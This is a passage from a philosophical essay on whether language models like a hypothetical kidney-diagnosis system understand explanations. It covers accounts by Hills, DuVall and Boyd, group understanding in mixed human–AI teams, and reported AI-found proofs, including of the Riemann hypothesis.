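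The rest of the argument is about how models produce their answers. A model predicts words whether it answers well or badly, so no answer from C could count against this part. Under Le Bihan's account, DuVall's case depends almost entirely on it, since he has already conceded the system's performance. His case still needs the premise that a system that predicts words can't also be working through possibilities. Cappelen and Dever found the same gap in the argument that chatbots are "just" autocomplete.

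DuVall's point about weighing explanations is harder to classify. He says that judging an explanation "best" is partly subjective, since one person cares most about simplicity and another about thoroughness, and that a model can't have this subjectivity. But a system can consistently favour simple explanations without feeling anything. Models also seem to have leanings of their own, which they sometimes follow instead of the user's. And if a hospital cares more about thoroughness than simplicity, a doctor can tell C so.

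DuVall acknowledges that none of the three accounts explicitly requires consciousness, although he thinks that a conscious model could probably grasp explanations.

### Planck's chauffeur

DuVall illustrates his view with a story, probably untrue, about the physicist Max Planck. After winning the Nobel Prize, Planck toured Germany giving the same lecture, and his chauffeur heard it so often that he offered to give it himself. They swapped clothes, and the chauffeur gave the lecture perfectly. Then a physicist in the audience asked a complicated question. The chauffeur replied that the question was so easy that he would let his chauffeur, who was really Planck, answer it.

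This chauffeur doesn't understand the material on Hills's account because he lacks most of the abilities it requires. He can recite an explanation but can't do anything else with it, and one unexpected question is enough to reveal this. DuVall compares a language model to a chauffeur who has heard nearly every lecture and the questions that might follow, and he says that even a chauffeur who had memorised every possible question and answer wouldn't grasp the material.

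That last chauffeur is much like Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up all its replies. If grasping just is having certain abilities, and he has them all as far as any test could show, then he grasps the physics. To deny this, DuVall has to assume that the abilities count only when they are produced in the right way. Someone who defines grasping by abilities alone hasn't accepted that assumption, so the comparison begs the question against them.

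Hills's wording gives DuVall a possible reply. Drawing a conclusion from Q arguably means reasoning from Q, and a man who recites a stored sentence hasn't reasoned, even if the sentence is correct. On this reading, the all-knowing chauffeur lacks several of the six abilities after all, and DuVall can say so without begging the question. But DuVall then needs evidence that C is reciting too. Showing that C learned from text isn't enough, because Planck also learned a lot of physics by reading.

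There are also probably too many answers for anything to store. Forty yes-or-no findings can be combined into about a trillion different patient records. If C gives sensible answers about records that a tester puts together at random, it can't be looking most of them up.

### Results that were not in the training data

DuVall submitted his thesis in spring 2026. Later that year, language models produced results that were not in any training text, which is strong evidence against the claim that they only regurgitate what they were trained on.

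One of these results concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in linear time without making random choices. Linear time means that doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that there was already a linear-time algorithm that used random choices, but the best one without them was very slightly slower than linear. Closing that gap had been a major open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They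 verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

The other result settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. For example, if we rotate ordinary space around a vertical line, points on the line stay on it, and points in the horizontal plane through the origin stay in the plane. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no, in which an internal Claude model constructed an operator without one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed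 that the formal proof passes three separate proof checkers and that its statement matches the original problem. The paper presenting the proof is only five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследования* (Antipov, 2026).

Some apparently new AI results turn out to be old. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). An overlooked earlier solution is much less likely for famous problems that specialists had worked on for decades. The Claude model could learn from older counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, but none of those solved the Hilbert-space problem. People also build on earlier work, and we don't usually call that regurgitation.

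DuVall's claim is about language models in general, so one original proof refutes the premise that they can only repeat what they have memorised. But it doesn't show that the model understood the proof, because in principle a system could find one by trying a huge number of steps and keeping whatever a proof checker accepts. Proving a theorem is also different from explaining why it is true. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz complaining that much of what she was reading was unclear and mentioned previous work without enough discussion. But when an expert reading one of these AI-written proofs asked the model for specific claims, it supplied them by combining parts of the paper, which the chauffeur couldn't have done.

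And a model that understands spanning trees might not understand kidneys, so C still needs tests of its own.

### Where the grasp is uneven

A teacher can usually test whether a pupil understands something by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. If a pupil can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, the teacher can expect them to recognise a verse that follows it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that this inference is unsafe for AI. One model explained the scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. The paper calls this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers found it in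 all the models and subjects they tested.

In Hills's terms, the model could explain the scheme in its own words but couldn't apply it to a new case. The models in the study are old, and current ones would probably manage the rhyme, but inferring one ability from another is still a problem. A clear explanation of how diabetes damages the kidneys is good evidence that a human doctor has the other five abilities, but weaker evidence that C does, so a tester should check each ability separately.

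Newer models are much more reliable but still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, with an original and three variants that kept the same logic but changed the names, wording or layout. Each model attempted every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their calculated chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged 86%.

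Some of this drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the drop. Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three, whereas we would expect a model that lacked the ability altogether to fail all four. Among the top twelve models, 61–85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong attempts, compared with 11 on the other three versions combined. So the models mostly seem to have the relevant abilities, but a small change to a question can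 stop them from using those abilities successfully. This is a problem particularly for Hills's fourth and sixth abilities, which are about handling similar cases.

How much this matters for C is debatable. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and C reads text. On families without images, the top nine models got all sixteen attempts right 83–97% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, so an occasional mistake on an easy question can't show that someone doesn't understand.

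In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a detail that had changed. This type of mistake is more worrying for medicine because a patient's record can look like a textbook case of diabetic kidney disease except for one line that rules it out. If C overlooks that line, its explanation will sound just as good as a correct one.

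### What happens inside

The dispute about the chauffeur is partly about whether good performance *is* understanding or only evidence of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the formula ignores.

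If understanding consists in performing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If it depends on what is inside the program, EQUATION understands them better, because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues call these ability-based and model-based accounts. EQUATION can still understand better on both accounts if the ability includes coping with new cases. For example, EQUATION can compute that an object falls about 30.6 metres in 2.5 seconds, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless somebody has measured the distance for that time.

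A person who adopts an ability-based account therefore doesn't have to accept the chauffeur's lecture as proof of understanding. They can require right answers to new questions. It is hard to know how far to generalise from those answers, because a finite number of tests can't cover every situation. EQUATION, for example, may predict falls in a vacuum very well but predict poorly how a feather falls through air. Looking inside the system helps, because someone who finds the formula can work out where it will fail.

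In model-based accounts of understanding, it isn't clear which internal features matter, and, as with belief, the system must use a feature, not just contain it. A system can also perform well with a bad internal model. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. By contrast, researchers used probes to recover the board state from a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the game Othello, which suggests that it had learned to represent the game.

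Some accounts also require a system to have acquired its model or abilities through the right sort of connection to what it understands. C has never examined a patient, but it learned from text by doctors who have. It is controversial whether this indirect connection is enough.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Beckmann and Queloz, uses evidence about mechanisms to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a model has an internal feature that connects the different ways something can appear. For C, this might be one feature that responds to "renal failure", "his kidneys are giving out" and the same phrase in French. The next level is understanding the state of the world, which requires connecting features into facts and keeping track of changes, such as a patient starting a new drug. At the highest level, which they call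 principled understanding, the model relies on a mechanism that connects facts instead of a collection of memorised ones.

Arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, is a simple example of the highest level. A small network can memorize the sums in its training data and fail on the rest. With more training, it can develop a general method that also works for sums it has never seen. Researchers have identified such a method inside a network, so the evidence for it goes beyond improved scores.

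Beckmann and Queloz think this is still very different from human understanding, partly because a model often has several mechanisms for the same task working in parallel. One may apply a general principle while others are rules of thumb. This could help explain the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, since a slight change in wording might give a rule of thumb more influence over the answer. It also makes "Does C understand?" too coarse a question, because C might have both a good general mechanism for working out what damages kidneys and a crude association between "diabetes" and "kidney disease", with both affecting its output.

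### Six questions for the kidney model

Chen and colleagues advise anyone testing for understanding to specify the system, what it is supposed to understand, and which account of understanding they are using. Here, the system is C without internet access. It is supposed to understand why this patient has chronic kidney disease, a much narrower target than kidney medicine as a whole. The test uses Hills's account, with one question for each ability.

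| Ability | Question for C | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | "Imagine a hormone, velorin, that scars the kidneys by raising the pressure in their filters. What would a drug that blocks it do for a patient with too much velorin?" | It should slow further damage but wouldn't remove existing scars |
| Explain in its own words | "Explain this patient's disease to a plumber, and say where the comparison with a water filter breaks down." | Years of high blood sugar have damaged the filters in his kidneys; unlike a water filter, they can't simply be cleaned or replaced |
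| Conclude P from Q | "This man has had diabetes for twenty years and has these test results. What is probably wrong with his kidneys?" (with the diagnosis removed from the record) | Probably chronic kidney disease, though he needs further tests |
| Draw a conclusion about a similar case | "A woman of 20 developed type 1 diabetes two months ago. Has it probably damaged her kidneys yet?" | Probably not, because this damage usually takes years |
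| Explain P | "This man has chronic kidney disease. Why?" (with his diabetes mentioned only once, late in a long record) | His long-standing diabetes, probably made worse by his high blood pressure |
| Explain a similar case | "Another man had kidney disease for ten years before he developed diabetes. He has many cysts in both kidneys, as his father did. Why is he ill?" | Probably an inherited cystic disease; the diabetes came too late to have started it |

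The answer to the question about velorin isn't in any textbook, because the hormone doesn't exist. The questions about the young woman and the man with cysts are the best tests of whether C relies on a crude association, since a system that merely linked diabetes with kidney disease would get both wrong. A tester should ask each question several times, in fresh conversations, changing the ages, the order of the facts and the irrelevant details.

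A correct answer to "Why?" shows that C can explain P, but it doesn't show what led C to P.

The same method works for the other two accounts. To test for Khalifa's comparison of explanations, the doctors could ask C to rank diabetes, high blood pressure and long-term use of painkillers as causes and say what evidence would change the ranking. They could then add that evidence to the record and see whether the ranking changes. For Le Bihan's account, they could ask what would probably have happened if the patient had controlled his blood sugar from the start but not his blood pressure. C should answer that his kidneys would probably be healthier but would still have been at risk.

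Suppose C answers five of Hills's questions correctly in every version, but blames diabetes for the other man's illness in three versions out of ten. On Hills's account, we could reasonably say that C understands why our patient is ill, though less securely than a specialist who never makes that mistake. The doctors could use its explanation of a typical case with some confidence, but they should check the order of events themselves whenever a patient has a second possible cause.

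## Judging whether a group that includes the system understands

In a hospital, C would probably contribute alongside others. Doctors A and B each understand part of why the patient has chronic kidney disease, and C may understand more than either doctor. So we can ask whether the three together understand why he is ill, and whether C is a member of that group or only part of its equipment.

People often talk as if groups understand things. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd cites a neuroscientist who said that a working group at the US National Institutes of Health understands how the culture of science enables harassment. We also consult groups as experts, and groups do things that seem to require more than any one person knows. The crew of the USS Palau brought their ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, although nobody on the bridge could have done it alone. Boyd doesn't think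 such cases prove that groups know or understand anything, but he thinks the simplest explanation may be that they do.

### Three views

A nihilist about group understanding holds that groups never literally understand. The deflationary and inflationary accounts of group belief also extend to understanding. A deflationist says a group understands if and only if all or most of its members do, and an inflationist denies that the members' understanding is all that matters.

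A nihilist about group understanding can still say "the team understands" as a useful fiction, much as people say that the sun rises, and can describe what each member understands and how well they work together. But if the team can answer questions that no member could answer alone, the nihilist has to describe that ability too, and the description may closely resemble an account of group understanding.

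Boyd objects that the deflationary account may do little more than stipulate that a group understands when enough of its members do. He also thinks it gives wrong answers.

### When members have different reasons

In Boyd's main example, two historians, Celine and Tamika, disagree about why Rome fell. Celine thinks the main cause was barbarian invasion, and Tamika thinks it was government corruption. In the story, either would have been enough to bring Rome down, so each historian has found a real cause and understands the fall to some degree. On the deflationary account, the pair therefore understands it too.

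Boyd thinks that two historians who disagree about why Rome fell do not, as a group, understand why it fell. Each can explain the fall and draw conclusions from it, but they can't do so together. Anyone who asks them why Rome fell will get two competing answers and probably leave confused, and they also disagree about what the fall implies about other empires.

Similarly, suppose the patient asks Doctors A and B what he should have done differently. Doctor A says he should have controlled his blood sugar and that his blood pressure did little harm. Doctor B says the reverse. Both partly understand his illness, but he can't get a consistent explanation from them.

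The example depends on the members rejecting each other's reasons. If the doctors had just not discussed their answers, the patient could combine them himself. A deflationist might therefore require most members to understand P on the same grounds. We would then have to count the members' reasons as well as their conclusions, which leads to another problem.

### Counting votes on the kidney team

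Suppose that understanding why the patient is ill requires believing at least four things: P (the diagnosis), Q (the diabetes), R (the high blood pressure), and that P is true because of both Q and R. Suppose also that Doctor A missed the blood pressure readings in the record, Doctor B missed the diabetes, and C took in both. The table shows how many members believe each statement, depending on how we treat C.

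| Statement | C is a member and a believer | C is not a member | C is a member but believes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Q | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| R | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| P because Q | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| P because R | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| P because Q and R | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The column in which C is a believer has the same pattern as one of Boyd's examples, which he bases on the philosopher Philip Pettit's "doctrinal paradox". If the members vote directly on the full explanation, only C accepts it, so the group doesn't believe it. If they vote on one reason at a time, the group believes Q, R, "P because Q" and "P because R", and we can infer that it believes P because of both. Boyd finds the two procedures equally plausible. He doesn't say the problem is insoluble, but a deflationist has to give a reason to prefer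 one.

With an AI on the team, the result also depends on whether the AI believes anything. If C doesn't, neither Q nor R has a majority, whether we remove C from the team or keep it as a member with no beliefs. The group still believes P, but on a reason-by-reason vote it believes no reason for P, even though each doctor has one. So two people who agree about everything C does could disagree about the team. Someone who credits C with belief because its outputs fit the right pattern might conclude that the team has the full explanation, while someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would conclude that it has none.

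This holds even if both doctors know about both conditions but each blames only one. Q and R then have majorities in every column, but the votes on "P because Q" and "P because R" stay the same.

A majority vote is a poor measure of what a group believes if each conversation with C is its own agent, as Goldstein and Lederman think, because anyone could then add members in a few seconds. A doctor could open two more chats with C and get the same answer in each. The team would then have five members, three of whom believe that P is true because of both Q and R. Under both voting procedures, the team would now count as believing the full explanation, although nobody has learned anything.

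### How a group could grasp something

The inflationary account avoids voting, but a group's understanding must still depend on its members in some way. It would be odd if a hospital understood kidney disease when nobody in it had any relevant beliefs or skills. One possibility is that the dependence works as it does in Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief, where a group believes P when its members have openly committed themselves to accepting P together, even if none of them privately believes it. But understanding also requires grasping, and it isn't obvious how a group could grasp an explanation that none of its members grasps.

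Boyd starts with an example of physical grasping. A man falls into a fast river, and a friend throws him a rope but can't pull him in alone. Three other people take hold, and together they pull him to shore, adjusting their pull if something is in the way. The group has a grip on the rope that no member could maintain alone.

According to Boyd, a group grasps P and the reasons for it if the group represents them and its members are mutually reliant. Members are mutually reliant when they recognise that they are contributing to the shared goal of understanding P and that, in the circumstances, they could not achieve it alone. Boyd leaves open how the group represents P and the reasons for it.

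Boyd illustrates this with two car repair shops whose mechanics are equally skilled. At Dependable Autobody, each car goes from one specialist to the next, and each specialist trusts the others to have done their part. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics distrust each other, work in isolation and constantly repeat each other's checks. Suppose faults in a car's brakes and wheel alignment combine to cause an odd noise. Both shops will eventually stop the noise, but only the mechanics at Dependable can tell the owner what caused it, because they communicate well enough to find a problem that involves two specialisms. He concludes that Dependable understands the noise and Dysfunctional doesn't.

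The group's members must rely on one another. If the man who threw the rope is a bodybuilder who could manage alone, and his friends hold on only to look helpful, then he, not the group, has a grip on the rope. People in a large laboratory might rely only on their own small team, which Boyd allows as long as the teams rely on one another.

One objection is that Dependable's mechanics only produce understanding, as several experts might by each explaining part of a subject to a student. Boyd replies that the student ends up understanding the whole subject, whereas no mechanic understands the whole car. If there is understanding of the whole car, the group must have it. This won't persuade a nihilist, who can say that the shop contains only several well-arranged partial understandings. But it challenges anyone who thinks the whole car is understood and denies that groups understand.

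The kidney team, as described so far, fails Boyd's test because its three members read the same record separately and none needs the others to reach P. The hospital could change this by dividing the work, with Doctor A examining and questioning the patient, Doctor B interpreting the scans, and C reading twenty years of notes that neither doctor has time for. If all three recognise that they need each other's findings, they may grasp the explanation as a group.

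A better model could make it less likely that the group understands. If C could do everything the doctors do, it would be like the bodybuilder, and the doctors would contribute nothing. C might understand the illness, and the doctors might learn about it from C, but they would not rely on each other. For now, C at least needs someone to examine the patient.

### Whether C can recognise that it relies on others

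DuVall denies that language models understand anything, and he also denies that they can help a group to understand in the inflationary sense. He says mutual reliance requires that the members share a goal, are aware of sharing it, depend on one another to reach it, and are aware of that dependence.

Mutual reliance doesn't require trust. DuVall imagines four pupils who must perform a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*. They barely know each other and don't think about whether the others will do well. Each learns a part because the assignment needs all four, and the performance succeeds. DuVall counts them as mutually reliant because they all recognise that they couldn't do it alone.

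He then replaces one person in a similar group with an AI. At a technology company, John writes JavaScript, Paul writes Python and George manages the product. The company has laid off its Java programmer, so George gives the Java work to Ringo, a language model. George doesn't understand Ringo's code but puts it where he is told. The product works, and at meetings John and Paul say only that everything looks good.

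DuVall accepts that Ringo depends on the others, since it can't install its own code and, in the story, can't write the other two languages. He is also willing to assume that it shares their goal, if having a goal only requires representing how one would like the world to be. But he argues that Ringo can't be aware of any of this. To recognise that it depends on the others, it would have to distinguish itself from them, and DuVall thinks language models have no sense of self because they have no experiences.

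The company may be a bad test case, because the team might lack understanding even if Ringo were a person. John and Paul hardly communicate with anyone, and George can't read the code he installs. If a bug arose from the way the Java and Python parts interact, they would probably be as baffled as the mechanics at Dysfunctional Autobody.

DuVall argues that without the requirement of awareness, far too many groups would count as understanding things. One example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto depends on the notebook, and in a loose sense it depends on him, since nobody else would use it. Yet it seems wrong to say that Otto and his notebook understand, as a group, how to get to a museum. Too many groups would still qualify if a shared goal were also required. DuVall and René Descartes both wanted to advance the theory of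 knowledge, DuVall depends on Descartes's work, and Descartes needed later philosophers to continue it, but they don't seem to form a group that understands something.

This is a good argument for requiring some kind of recognition, but it doesn't show that the recognition has to be conscious. Otto's notebook doesn't track what Otto is doing or what it needs from him, and Descartes had never heard of DuVall. C might differ from both if its internal states represent its own role, the doctors' roles and what it still needs from them.

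DuVall raises this objection himself, on behalf of functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do. They distinguish having experiences from having internal states that represent oneself as separate from one's surroundings and track one's abilities and limits. Language models appear to have some states of the second kind. They can represent their uncertainty, acknowledge their limitations and keep track of what a user has told them.

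DuVall replies that the dependence must also matter to the member, so that failure "would be felt". He says the mechanics at Dysfunctional Autobody know each other's roles but aren't mutually reliant, because they don't care about the shared project in the right way.

Boyd instead says that they work in isolation and distrust each other's competence, so they can't find faults that fall between two specialisms. They might care very much about the cars. When he defines mutual reliance, he writes that members must "recognize" certain things, and elsewhere that they are "aware" of them, but he doesn't require them to feel anything about those things.

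The requirement also fits badly with DuVall's own example of the school play. He describes the pupils as merely indifferent, yet counts them as mutually reliant. He could answer that the pupils, unlike a language model, are at least capable of caring. But if a group can understand something while its members don't actually care, he needs to explain why they must be capable of caring.

Boyd's text doesn't settle the matter in C's favour either. "Aware" often means consciously aware, and all the members in his examples are people, so he didn't need to say whether an unconscious system could qualify. DuVall may be right that real recognition requires experience, but he would need a theory of recognition to show it, because it doesn't follow from Boyd's account.

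If functional recognition is enough, the doctors can test C for it. They could give C a record without the blood results and see whether it asks Doctor A for them or makes them up. They could tell it that Doctor B has corrected the blood pressure readings and check whether it revises every conclusion based on the old ones. They could also tell it that Doctor B has left the team and see whether it points out that nobody is now reading the scans. These tests would be more informative than asking C whether it relies on its colleagues, because it could have learned to say "yes" from texts about teamwork. The doctors would also have to pass similar tests about C.

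### Whether the understanding has to be human

Someone who defines understanding by abilities could skip the question of what C recognises. They would ask the whole team the six questions from the previous section and check whether it answers well, whichever member supplies the answers. This works well for deciding whether to consult the team, but it doesn't show the hospital what would happen if C were unavailable.

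Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think this second issue is central to science. They imagine an oracle that always answers correctly but never explains its answers. People should use it, they say, but a world that relied on it couldn't explain why its vaccines worked, and couldn't carry on if the oracle disappeared. They argue that science should aim for understanding that people hold collectively and pass on to new researchers. The community must be able to explain and challenge its claims, and must keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system.

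They accept that a group can understand something that no single member fully grasps. But they argue that group understanding would be empty if no member had to grasp anything, so they require the grasp to be spread across the human members. They also require each generation to be able to reproduce what the last one understood, and cite Federica Malfatti's work on the role of teaching in understanding as support. A hospital would fail this requirement if its older doctors could explain C's diagnoses but its younger ones had never learned to.

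Their reason for leaving AI out is very different from DuVall's. They allow that AI systems could become members of the scientific community, since communities decide who is a member and have changed their minds before. But they say that AI systems can't yet be held responsible as members are and have no reputation at stake. Even if that changed, what an AI understood would not count towards human understanding, and they think people need to understand the world in order to decide together what to do in it. This reason rests on a view of what science is for, so no discovery about C's inner workings could refute it. They also don't really contradict anyone who says that a mixed team understands. "The team understands why he is ill" and "the doctors understand why he is ill" are different claims. One could be true and the other false, and the hospital may need to know whether each is true.

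One objection is that people already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Doctor A may accept a kidney specialist's opinion without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind it. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the specialist is a member of the community whom others can question and hold to account. If nobody can explain C's diagnosis, the community has no member it can question about the diagnosis or hold to account for it.

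Heidari and Mohseni don't conclude that people should refuse to use what they can't explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, and still prescribe lithium without that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish a verified finding, which someone has checked by accepted methods, from an understood one, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose that researchers state in their papers whether any human can explain a result found by AI, and disclose when an argument relies on an unexplained result. Funders should pay for explaining such results, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

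Suppose C diagnoses a patient with kidney disease from a pattern in his notes that no doctor recognises, and a biopsy confirms it. The doctors can treat him, but under this scheme his record should say that the diagnosis is verified and that nobody can explain how the notes indicated it. The next doctor would then know not to assume that a colleague had followed the reasoning.

The same scheme applies to the authors' own paper. They disclose that Claude drafted several passages from points that Heidari supplied and later edited, including the passage on whether AI could be a member of the scientific community. By their standard, they must be able to defend the argument without Claude's help.

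### Who understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true

In November 2026, mathematicians gained a very large finding that was verified but not understood. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only on one particular line, apart from a simple series of exceptions. The function is closely connected with the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given point can't stray very far from a known estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

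The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, which they could do without anyone following the argument. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separate programs checked the proof.

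People could therefore know that the hypothesis was true without knowing why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge is an obvious candidate for someone who did know. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released no paper explaining the proof. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was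 60,000 pages. He had decided he couldn't produce "anything readable anyway". So he probably understood the strategy much better than the details.

Claude may have understood more, but finding a proof doesn't show that. Someone would have to ask it why particular steps work and what would happen if those steps were changed. They would also have to specify which Claude they were asking, since the work took months and probably many conversations. Claude in a new conversation might have to work out the argument from the files, as a human reader would.

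Alpöge and Claude seem to have relied on each other, since apparently neither found the proof without the other. DuVall would object that Claude couldn't recognise this mutual reliance. A simpler objection is that Boyd requires a group's members to share the goal of *understanding* why something is true, while Alpöge and Claude were trying to prove it. The goal matters because two people can rely on each other completely and still build something they can't explain, even together.

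The mathematicians who began reading the proof do have the right goal, and they made progress quickly. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three steps:

- Results from number theory put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, and the limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
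- If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, it would show up as a violation of that limit somewhere in those stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
- The function has a symmetry that reflects points across the line. A zero on the left would have a partner on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The atlas describes the second and third steps as well understood. The first step is the difficult one and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. A reader can therefore understand why the hypothesis follows from the limit without understanding why the limit holds. On an account like Boyd's, where understanding comes in degrees, such a reader partly understands why the hypothesis is true.

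Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was at a similar stage. He checked the Lean proof on his university's computers and drafted a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean files contain the missing parts, so the gaps are in the guide, not the proof.

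The proof also became easier to read. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the shorter version proves the same theorems. The reduction shows how much of the original a reader can ignore, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily more illuminating.

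On the deflationary account, mathematicians as a group did not understand why the hypothesis was true, because far fewer than half of them did. Voting gives the same answer here under any procedure, because few people had views about the thirteen hypotheses, even though nearly everyone could accept the theorem.

This case exposes a weakness in Boyd's version of the inflationary account. His definition requires only that the group represent the theorem and the reasons for it, and that its members recognise that they are working towards understanding it and need each other. If the Lean files count as the group's representation of the reasons, a few dozen number theorists could have met both conditions on the day they started reading the proof. But they were reading it because they didn't yet understand it, so the conditions can't be sufficient. Boyd's own examples suggest a fix. The mechanics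 at Dependable Autobody can tell the owner what caused the noise, and a group of mathematicians should likewise have to explain the theorem and apply its ideas elsewhere. By that measure, the number theorists understood the last two steps of the proof by late November and much less of the first.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the lack of understanding diminishes the achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so they deny that this is one. Their objection is partly about the word "proof", since the theorem is true whatever we call the files that establish it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), written two months before the announcement, is more practical. Sanderson reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs mattered as a sign of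 human understanding, and that they are a weaker sign when a machine can produce them without it. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable to the credit people used to get for solving open problems.

Explaining the proof will probably take a long time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years, and that a number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Mathematicians are eager to hear it explained. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

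The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, it accepts that Alpöge's proof has been found and formally verified by computer, but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It adds that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

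Perhaps no single person will ever follow the whole argument. Specialists in different parts of number theory might each master some of the thirteen hypotheses and rely on one another for the rest. On Boyd's account, the group would understand the theorem if its members could together give a connected answer when asked why the limit holds, even if none of them could give it alone.

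## Defining what would count as the system's reason

Whether the doctors treat C as a colleague or as equipment, they will want to know what its diagnosis of kidney disease is based on. Suppose the patient's record includes an eGFR of 52, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. A result that stays below 60 for three months or more is one of the standard signs of the disease. The laboratory value supports the diagnosis, but that doesn't show that C relied on it. To find out whether it did, researchers first have to define what counts as relying on it, and philosophers disagree about this even for people.

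### Four accounts of basing

Most accounts of the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it, are causal. On these accounts, Doctor A believes P because of the patient's diabetes if her belief about the diabetes causes her belief that P in the right sort of way. Some require the reason to keep the belief in place, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a rope holding up a hanging plant. Others require only that the reason originally produced the belief. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so under the first requirement they no longer believe it for their original reason.

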